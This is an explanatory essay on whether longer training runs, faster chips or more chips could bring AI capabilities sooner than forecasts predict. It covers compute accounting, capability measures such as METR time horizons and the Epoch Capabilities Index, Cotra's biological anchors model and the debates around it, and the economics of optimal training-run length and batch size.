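# Could longer training runs or faster hardware bring AI capabilities sooner than forecast?

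## What the question asks

In a training run, a developer uses a large number of computer chips to adjust an AI model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model does well at some task. Researchers call the arithmetic that the chips perform "compute". Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, finds that the compute used to train them has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money. Models trained on more compute have also tended to be more capable. Many forecasts of AI progress rely on both trends. The forecaster extends the growth of compute into the future and estimates when models should reach a given level of ability.

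The question is whether a single training run or a new generation of chips could make a forecast of AI capabilities wrong by enough to matter. A developer might train for much longer than usual, or on much faster hardware, and produce a model years before forecasters expected it. The model might also turn out worse than forecast. Telling these cases apart requires a way to state the size of a run, some measures of ability, and a rule for what counts as a surprise.

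### The phases of a run

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which developers train in phases. In pretraining, the general first phase, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and an algorithm adjusts it based on its score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

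In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account in which pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and what follows is mostly elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out abilities the model already has. He concedes that newer algorithms can make this distinction less clear.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, for example to let it reason at length before it answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a shift of emphasis toward inference, with a growing role for learning when someone queries the model. Two products that share one pretraining run can therefore perform very differently.

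The size of a training run depends on which computation is counted. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which leaves out experiments and failed attempts. Epoch's database also records finetuning (further training of an already pretrained model) in a separate column. A published figure may therefore cover only part of the compute a developer used.

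### The size of a run

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, while the size of a run is a total. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the standard way to get from one to the other:

*size of run = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed used × time*

A cluster of 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. If the developer gets 40% of that, or 8 × 10^19, and trains for 145 days (about 12.5 million seconds), the training run uses about 10^27 FLOP.

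Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The run in the example is 50 times larger, or 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

The 40% allows for the time that chips in a large run spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, gives 30–50% as the typical range. A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision with which it stores numbers. Epoch counts a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one, so some of the apparent improvement in hardware speed can come from using lower precision.

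The formula makes it easier to distinguish three changes that people often confuse, each applied here to the 10^27 FLOP example.

- **Training longer.** If the developer trains for 290 days, the total doubles to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The model is also finished 145 days later.
- **Training on faster chips.** If each chip is twice as fast, the developer reaches 2 × 10^27 FLOP by day 145, or the original 10^27 by about day 73.
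- **Training on more chips.** With 400,000 chips the arithmetic is the same as with faster ones, but the developer has to buy, house and power twice as many, and more traffic between them may lower the share of their speed that the run uses.

If the training method is otherwise the same, a given increase in total compute should improve a model about as much whether it comes from a longer run or faster hardware. But a longer run also delays the model, so any gain in ability has to be weighed against the wait. Faster hardware adds no such delay once the chips are installed.

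Faster chips, more chips and longer training are already part of the trend. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold, while total training compute grew about 4.2-fold. (The three factors multiply to a little less than 4.2 because the records for some models are incomplete.) The share of chip speed used hardly changed. Longer training accounts for roughly a third of the growth, so a forecaster should expect this year's runs to last longer than last year's.

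A FLOP count also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which let a run of a given size produce a better model than before. Effective compute includes them by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Epoch AI estimates that gain at about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a run of 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms of a year ago. If physical compute grows 4.2-fold in the same year, effective compute grows about 12.6-fold, or 1.1 OOM.

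### Measuring the result

The measure closest to the training process is loss, also called log-perplexity: the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen. For each token, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes

*loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)*

A lower loss is better. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models, all on a dataset drawn from its own code. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%. Pachocki associates these small improvements with the arrival of fluent conversation, useful step-by-step reasoning and, most recently, strong results in mathematics and cybersecurity.

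A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or another score, as a function of compute, model size or data. Loss does not translate directly into abilities. Some abilities, called emergent capabilities, are near chance level in smaller models and clearly present in larger ones. Pachocki also points out that developers' figures are hard to compare because they test on different datasets, and that reasoning at the time of use makes a model far more capable without changing its loss.

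The time horizon measures work more directly. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure is human time, and GPT-5 is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

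This measure is an imperfect way to detect surprises. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model's horizon can rise sharply over the easier range even when its underlying ability has grown at the usual rate. METR regarded values above 16 hours as unreliable on its older task set, and its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

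The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, giving more credit for success on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

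### What counts as a surprise

A surprise is a gap, in either direction, between what a model can do and what forecasters predicted from inputs known beforehand. If a forecaster assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold in a year, and a developer then trains a model with 4.2 times the compute and gets the expected score, the result is not a surprise, even if the training run is the largest ever. A surprise can occur because a developer used more compute than anyone had foreseen, or because the added compute improved the model's abilities more or less than the scaling law implied.

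In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Writing in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) find it interesting that 174 is above what the earlier trend would have predicted, but they add that it is "just one data point". The score also doesn't show whether compute, better algorithms or something else produced the gap.

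The inputs are often uncertain. Epoch considers its best-documented compute estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. An apparent surprise may therefore come from a wrong estimate of the training run's size.

Most surprises would not change anyone's plans, so a surprise counts as timeline-affecting only if it moves the forecast date of a named milestone by six months or more. The milestone must be checkable, such as a time horizon of one month, because nobody can say how far the date of a vague event has moved. The six-month threshold is a convention; three months or a year would be just as defensible, but would change how many past surprises qualify. For scale, effective compute rises about 3.5-fold in six months at the growth rates above.

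### A jump or a change of pace

How much sooner capabilities arrive depends on whether a surprise is a one-time jump or a lasting change of pace. Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 12 points a year. If a model arrives 6 points above the trend and scores then rise at the same pace as before, every later milestone comes six months early, whether it was one year away or five. If the pace instead doubles to 24 points a year and stays there, every later milestone arrives in half the time, so one that was a year away comes six months early and one that was four years away comes two years early.

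Under this definition, doubling the length of a training run is a jump, because getting the same boost again would require doubling the length again, and runs would soon become impractically long. One unusually fast generation of chips is also a jump. Hardware changes the pace only if chips keep improving faster than they used to.

OpenAI's loss figures are the clearest recent sign of a change of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. The faster period is still short, so it may reflect a few good models in a row rather than a new trend.

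The pace of AI progress can change for reasons other than compute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions: progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR examined the company for 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

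That estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even so, the case is a reason not to credit every acceleration to longer runs or faster chips.

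### The steps of the judgement

Whether extra compute could bring a milestone forward by six months depends on several links, and a weak one anywhere can break the chain. In order, the questions are:

1. Why might compute alone be enough, and what are the objections?
2. How much more compute than forecast can a developer get, through longer runs, faster chips or more of them?
3. How far does the extra compute lower loss?
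4. What does a lower loss imply about new abilities?
5. How much can RL and inference compute add after pretraining?
6. Which large runs in the past beat the forecasts, and which disappointed?
7. By how many months does a surprise of a given size move a milestone?
8. How much uncertainty remains, and how should a forecaster express it as a probability?

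## The argument that compute alone might be enough, and the objections

The argument has two premises. Known methods of training AI produce better models when developers use more compute, and nobody has tried those methods with more than a tiny fraction of the compute that might one day exist. A larger amount may therefore be enough to produce transformative AI, a forecasters' term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

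The conclusion is weak because "may" could mean a 1% chance or a 90% chance. To forecast a date, a forecaster must also claim that the improvement extends to the abilities that would transform the world, and that developers can reach the necessary compute within a few decades. Few people dispute that models have improved with compute so far. Most objections concern the two added claims.

### Origins of the idea

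The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, that a shortage of computing power was holding AI back. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he forecast when strong AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, retells the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain scientists understood best, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He then extended a graph of computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

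In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew what he called the Bitter Lesson from the history of AI. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the online publication Transformer, the lesson is that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the rules left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. Neural networks learn from data instead. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind their success were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute.

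The writer Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in 2020, after the release of GPT-3. His "scaling hypothesis" was that neural networks acquire more general abilities as they grow and train on more data, without any new principle of design. He also estimated that a network of GPT-3's type, but the size of a human brain, would predict text as well as a person after 10^30 FLOP of training. The researcher Lukas Finnveden found the extrapolation odd because Gwern had taken GPT-3's score on one word-prediction test and assumed that it would improve at the slower rate of a different measure. Finnveden thought that if the test score kept improving at its own rate, 10^27 FLOP might be enough, a thousandth of Gwern's estimate.

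Finnveden's doubt appears in a footnote to Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), an essay that restated the hypothesis as a quantitative question.

### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, asks the reader to imagine that in 2016 every computer becomes 12 orders of magnitude faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Over the next five years researchers have the same ideas as in reality, but a trillion times more compute to try them with. GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In the hypothetical their developers use 10^35. He sketches five things that people could build:

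- OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. Its developers train it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, which takes about 10^34 FLOP, and spend some of the remainder on predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained for another 10^34 FLOP on the world's text, audio and video. Users build a library of functions on top of it, such as breaking a vague question into parts or checking a claim. They join these into "bureaucracies" that can act as agents, and let 50,000 of them compete over 50,000 generations.
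- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a planet-sized virtual world. That might take 10^41 FLOP if done nature's way, so the designers have to be a million times more efficient. They could start with large-brained land animals, for example, and reward intelligence directly.
- Skunkworks gives engineers a million times more compute for each simulation of a design, and searches through 1,000 variations of the design over 1,000 generations.
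- Neuromorph begins with a scan of someone's brain, fills in the unknown details at random and simulates every neuron. One simulated year costs about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo then asks how likely it is that transformative AI would appear in this world by the end of 2020, which amounts to asking whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. He puts the probability at 90%, and writes that it would be 99% if he made no allowance for unknown problems and for the views of people who disagree. He grants that some amount of compute must be enough, since a large enough neural network can approximate any function and a large enough search can find the right design. The disagreement is over whether a large but not absurd amount would be enough.

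A review on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, praised the essay's question but criticised its examples. The reviewer complained that Kokotajlo states how much compute each example would use but leaves the reader to assume that the result would be transformative. Skunkworks would give engineers better simulations, but Kokotajlo doesn't show what they would invent with them. Nobody knows whether 50,000 generations of bureaucracies is a lot or a little. A smaller version of that project would have fitted within GPT-3's budget, but nobody had run one.

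Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He had described how people would train the systems but had mostly left out the argument that the results would be transformative, partly to save space and partly because he was wary of publishing designs for advanced AI. He replied that the essay was mainly useful for pinning down what people disagreed about, and that he could have made much the same point with six extra OOMs, though not with three. Doubling the length of a training run adds only 0.3 OOM, far less than the three he conceded would be too few, so one can accept his 90% and still expect little from the next doubling.

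The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected specifically to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so simulating 100 generations of 100 worms would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or $3 worth of computing. Shah argued that if the method worked, someone should already have produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be unusually hard for their size, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron separately, while human genes have to give more general instructions to billions of neurons. Shah answered that even a hundredfold penalty would raise the cost only to $300. He expected the main difficulty to be many small unknowns, such as how to wire the neurons together, which researchers discover only when they try. His objection is a good reason to doubt that compute can replace knowledge of the brain, but it has less force against OmegaStar and GPT-7, which are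 larger versions of systems that already worked.

After talking to people who gave lower answers, Kokotajlo listed the reasons twelve OOMs might not be enough and lowered his own answer to 80%. He put the chance that scaling laws break down within the next six OOMs at about 20%. A breakdown would probably cause GPT-7 to fail, and perhaps OmegaStar, but not the projects that rely on simulation or evolution. He gave 10% to the possibility that transformative tasks require training with very slow feedback, which would take more than even 10^35 FLOP, and 5% to unknown obstacles, such as an ingredient of intelligence that no feasible search would find. He treated shortages of data or electricity as delays of a couple of years. Contrary opinions among academics and in financial markets changed his estimate only a little.

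### From required compute to a date

Kokotajlo designed his question to fit a model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) separately estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020 and when a developer could afford that much.

Nobody can measure the first quantity, so Cotra estimates it by analogy with biology. She uses six analogies, or anchors. For four of them she calculates training compute with a formula:

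*training compute = F × H × K × P^α*

Here F is the compute that the model uses per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points that a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In next-word prediction the feedback is almost immediate. In learning to run a long project, it might take months. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.)

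Cotra's central guess for F is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain. For P it is about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain, and α is around 0.8. H is her largest source of uncertainty, and she considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, raising it from one second to a million seconds (about 12 days) adds six OOMs to the answer.

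| Anchor | What Cotra compares training with | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain scale, H up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, H from 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
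| Long horizon | As for short horizon, H from a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's summary, which gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's own text.

Cotra turns each anchor into a probability distribution and takes a weighted average of the distributions. She also rules out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and lowers the probability of amounts up to 10^27, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model by then. The median of the combined distribution is about 10^35 FLOP, the amount in Kokotajlo's hypothetical.

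The second half of the model supplies the dates. For each future year, Cotra estimates the largest run that a developer could afford:

*affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms*

According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Spending on a single run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below the compute a developer can afford that year. For instance, the probability is about 50% in the year when a developer can afford the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP. The model gave roughly 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

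The answer to Kokotajlo's question directly affects these dates. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, where Cotra says 50%, but agrees with her about everything else. Every probability below that point is then multiplied by 1.6. Cotra's 30% probability for a date a little after 2040 becomes 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier. Kokotajlo considers this a conservative estimate of the shift.

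Timing also depends on how fast developers move through the OOMs. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that twelve OOMs would take about 75 years at the long-run rate of computing progress, but only about 12 years at the recent growth rate of the largest training runs. Kokotajlo expected a pace between the two, with slow hardware progress and rising budgets. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six extra OOMs were enough with the ideas of 2020.

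### Objections to the anchors

Matthew Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra's model should do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty. Its distribution for required compute already runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. His main complaint was that Cotra used a single guess for each of the trends in price, algorithms and spending, so the final dates left out her uncertainty about them and should have covered an even wider range. He also expected the price of compute to halve only every three to four years, which would make the dates later. Before 2020 he had thought that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his estimate much.

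With a range this wide, even a run ten times larger than anyone had forecast would also have only a small chance of being the one to cross the threshold. Spreading 90% of the probability evenly over 20 OOMs, for example, would put 4.5 percentage points on each OOM. Someone who expects the threshold within the next few OOMs would give such a run a much higher chance of crossing it.

One commenter replied to Barnett that extra uncertainty makes both very late and very early dates more likely. The early side turned out to matter more. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the model with what happened after 2020. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved by 200%. She also made smaller errors in the same direction, including not allowing for longer training runs.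 Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Crossing twelve OOMs takes about 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 years at the actual one.

Cotra said in her report that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised her on this point, noting that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. His larger claim was that her complicated model depended on one or two guesses, above all that hardware would keep improving. Alexander thinks he was right about this dependence but wrong about which guess would fail. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, moved to 2030. The choice of anchor mattered much less; Alexander reports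 that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the result.

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he treats the date of AGI as depending on three factors: the available computing power, which anybody can graph; progress in understanding intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure; and how much compute AGI takes at each level of understanding, about which, he writes, "we know almost nothing". Ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast, as it ruined Moravec's. He also doesn't think the brain is a good guide to how much compute AGI needs. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another, so he argues that a designer who knew what they were doing could build a mind with far less computation than a brain uses.

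Yudkowsky also doubted that the methods of 2021 would lead to AGI. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. He still expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would find better methods.

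Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route would become affordable, without assuming that AGI would come from present methods. If a cheaper route exists, somebody will probably take it earlier, so her dates are a soft upper bound. He had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. This defence works only if the expensive route leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky called that claim "probably false", while Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version was probably true.

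Events since then have favoured Karnofsky on the methods and Yudkowsky on the dates. Alexander finds that up to early 2026 scaling laws had mostly held and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. The largest break in the trend came around 2024, with models that use extra compute to reason before they answer, but he considers it too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. This does not cleanly test the levelling-off guess, because that guess was about the exact GPT design and training techniques of the time, and developers have changed both. But Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks too late, as Yudkowsky had said it was.

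### The claim that something is missing

Today's sceptics generally accept that larger models have been better. According to Transformer, they share the conviction that evolution gave human minds some basic element of intelligence that training a language model on text cannot recreate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to show what scale could do, with the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012. He now calls the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and says that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

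The objectors' best evidence is how much experience AI systems need. A learner in Florida can pass a driving test after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and its cars still sometimes drive in circles. A language model trained on every book about driving can't drive. Most language models also stop learning when training ends, because their parameters stay fixed while people use them.

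The sceptics disagree about the cause. LeCun blames the architecture of language models, which predict raw data one token at a time. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that omits irrelevant detail, and makes its predictions in that form. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and help to train the first. The aim is a world model, which lets an AI agent work out the likely results of an action before taking it. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, is working on this, and a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has followed commands to move objects it had never seen. Other researchers have left leading AI companies to work on systems that learn by trial and error, without human text. So far these alternatives have worked mainly on short, specific tasks, so the sceptics are also extrapolating.

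On the other side, Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and notes that language models can now do many long, complicated tasks without supervision. They may reach AGI, by any definition, before any of the alternatives is ready. People who believe in scale can also accept the evidence about learning. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because AI models need many more examples than people do, but she treated this inefficiency as something developers can make up for with more data and compute. She also suggested that the models of 2020 might have learned new skills slowly because they were too small, in which case scale would fix the problem.

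LeCun argues that no realistic amount of compute would be enough. He rejects the claim that improvement in language models extends to human-level ability, and if he is right, a much longer training run will produce little more than a better language model. If, as Sutskever's remark suggests, the field needs new ideas and big computers to test them on, faster chips could still bring advanced AI sooner, because researchers could try more ideas in the same time. The gain would then come from better algorithms, and a formula fitted to past training runs would not predict it.

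## How much extra compute a developer can get

A developer can increase the compute in a training run by training for longer, using faster chips or using more chips. Of these, training for longer can add the least compute beyond the trend.

### The longest sensible run

The simplest way to get more compute is to train for longer, but a run started early uses older chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The longest training run* how long a run can last before a rival who starts later with better equipment overtakes it.

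They begin with a developer who has a fixed budget, must finish by date T, and buys all the chips on date S, when the run starts. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at rate g, the developer gets

*compute per dollar = H × e^(gS) × (T − S)*

where H is the price-performance of chips at date zero. Suppose the developer puts off the start by one day. The chips improve by the fraction g × (one day), while the time left shrinks by the fraction (one day) ÷ (T − S). Waiting pays until the two fractions are equal, so the best length is

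*T − S = 1/g*

Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. That gives a growth rate, g, of 0.281 a year and a best training run length of 3.56 years, or about 43 months, whatever the budget or deadline. Compute falls fairly slowly on either side of that length, and a two-year run still ends with 87% as much as a 43-month run.

Budgets and algorithms improve too, which gives the developer more reason to wait. In the basic model the growth rates simply add up, and the best length is one divided by their sum. The article puts algorithmic progress at 0.541 a year, from a 44-fold gain over seven years in computer vision, and the growth of budgets at 1.03. Recomputing each case gives:

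| What improves over time | Combined rate per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 43 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 14.6 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.2 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets, with chips added during the run | 0.281 | 43 months |
| All three, with chips added during the run | No simple sum | 10.2 months |

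Older copies of the article mistakenly give 2.52 months where this table has 6.5. A figure of 2.52 months would need a combined rate of about 4.8 a year. Sevilla and colleagues corrected their table in June 2023 after a reader, Nick Gabrieli, noticed the error, but their conclusion still gives 2.5 months.

In the last two rows, the developer can buy more chips and add them during the run, so it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget before starting. It can still gain by waiting for better algorithms, because it may have to settle the training recipe at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added the last row in May 2026, using an analysis by Sebastian DeLorenzo. Solving its equation numerically with the same growth rates gives 10.2 months.

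### How long runs last in practice

Developers don't seem to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a study by participants in a 2023 mentorship programme, compared the model with 95 past runs. The average run used a chip type that was 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. Longer runs did not use worse chips, which they would have if developers had been trading chip quality against run length. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict to plan around.

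The study also gives reasons to doubt two assumptions. New chips come out only every year or two, so a developer who waits two months usually gets the same chips. Chips also keep much of their value after a run ends, so buying them shortly before a deadline wastes less money than the formula implies.

The limits themselves held up better. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which was within every limit in the table above. It did exceed a limit of 5.4 months that the study had calculated from all three trends with a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. Developers have other reasons to keep runs short, such as competition and the risk of hardware failures, so runs can stay within a limit even if nobody calculates it.

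Epoch AI later looked only at the largest language models and found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year among 38 released after 2020. Algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, which are continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30. These add up to 1.40, so the best length for a run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). Epoch AI left out rising budgets because it believes developers can now add chips during a run. If these trends continue, runs will reach that length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

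Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute should slow unless developers add chips faster. Without the 1.4-fold annual increase in run length, compute growth would fall from 4.2-fold a year to threefold. Changes in training time are therefore more likely to slow compute growth unexpectedly than to speed it up. Faster research would make long runs even less attractive. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the best run length would fall below five months.

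By the same formula, a developer gains little by training up to the limit. An 8.6-month run is 2.9 times as long as a three-month run, but to finish on the same date it must start 5.6 months earlier, with older chips and algorithms. At Epoch AI's rates, it ends with only about 1.5 times the effective compute of the three-month run and 1.1 times that of a five-month run.

A developer could instead start on the same day and finish later. Extending a five-month run to ten months doubles its compute. But at a growth rate of 12.6-fold a year, effective compute at the frontier rises 2.9-fold during the five-month delay, so the finished model is behind the trend.

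### What faster chips change

A 100-day training run would finish 50 days sooner on chips twice as fast and 90 days sooner on chips ten times as fast. No chip could save more than 100 days. Faster hardware can therefore bring a model of a given size forward by six months only if its training run would otherwise have lasted more than six months.

The bigger benefit comes from using the time saved. The developer could complete seven such runs a year instead of three, and a failed idea would take up 50 days instead of 100.

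Adding chips is a less reliable way to save time, because the model has to finish one batch of tokens and have its parameters updated before it can start the next. More chips can share a larger batch, but beyond a critical batch size, the extra tokens improve each update too little to be worth the compute.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that this size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. For runs of up to 152 billion tokens, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the fitted formula

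*critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47*

where D is the number of training tokens. The number of updates is D divided by the batch size, so it grows as D^0.53. Ten times the data therefore needs at least 3.4 times as many updates in sequence. If the formula still held at 10 trillion tokens, the largest efficient batch would be about 30 million tokens and the run would need about 340,000 updates. At ten seconds each, they would take 39 days, and the developer could finish sooner only by making each update faster.

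Adding chips can speed up an update, but only until communication between chips becomes the bottleneck. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a share of the batch. The groups then combine their calculated changes to the model. Each group must receive about two numbers per parameter for every batch, however many groups there are. Doubling the number of groups halves each group's arithmetic but leaves its communication almost unchanged, so eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting. Developers can also split the model itself across chips, which requires other kinds of communication.

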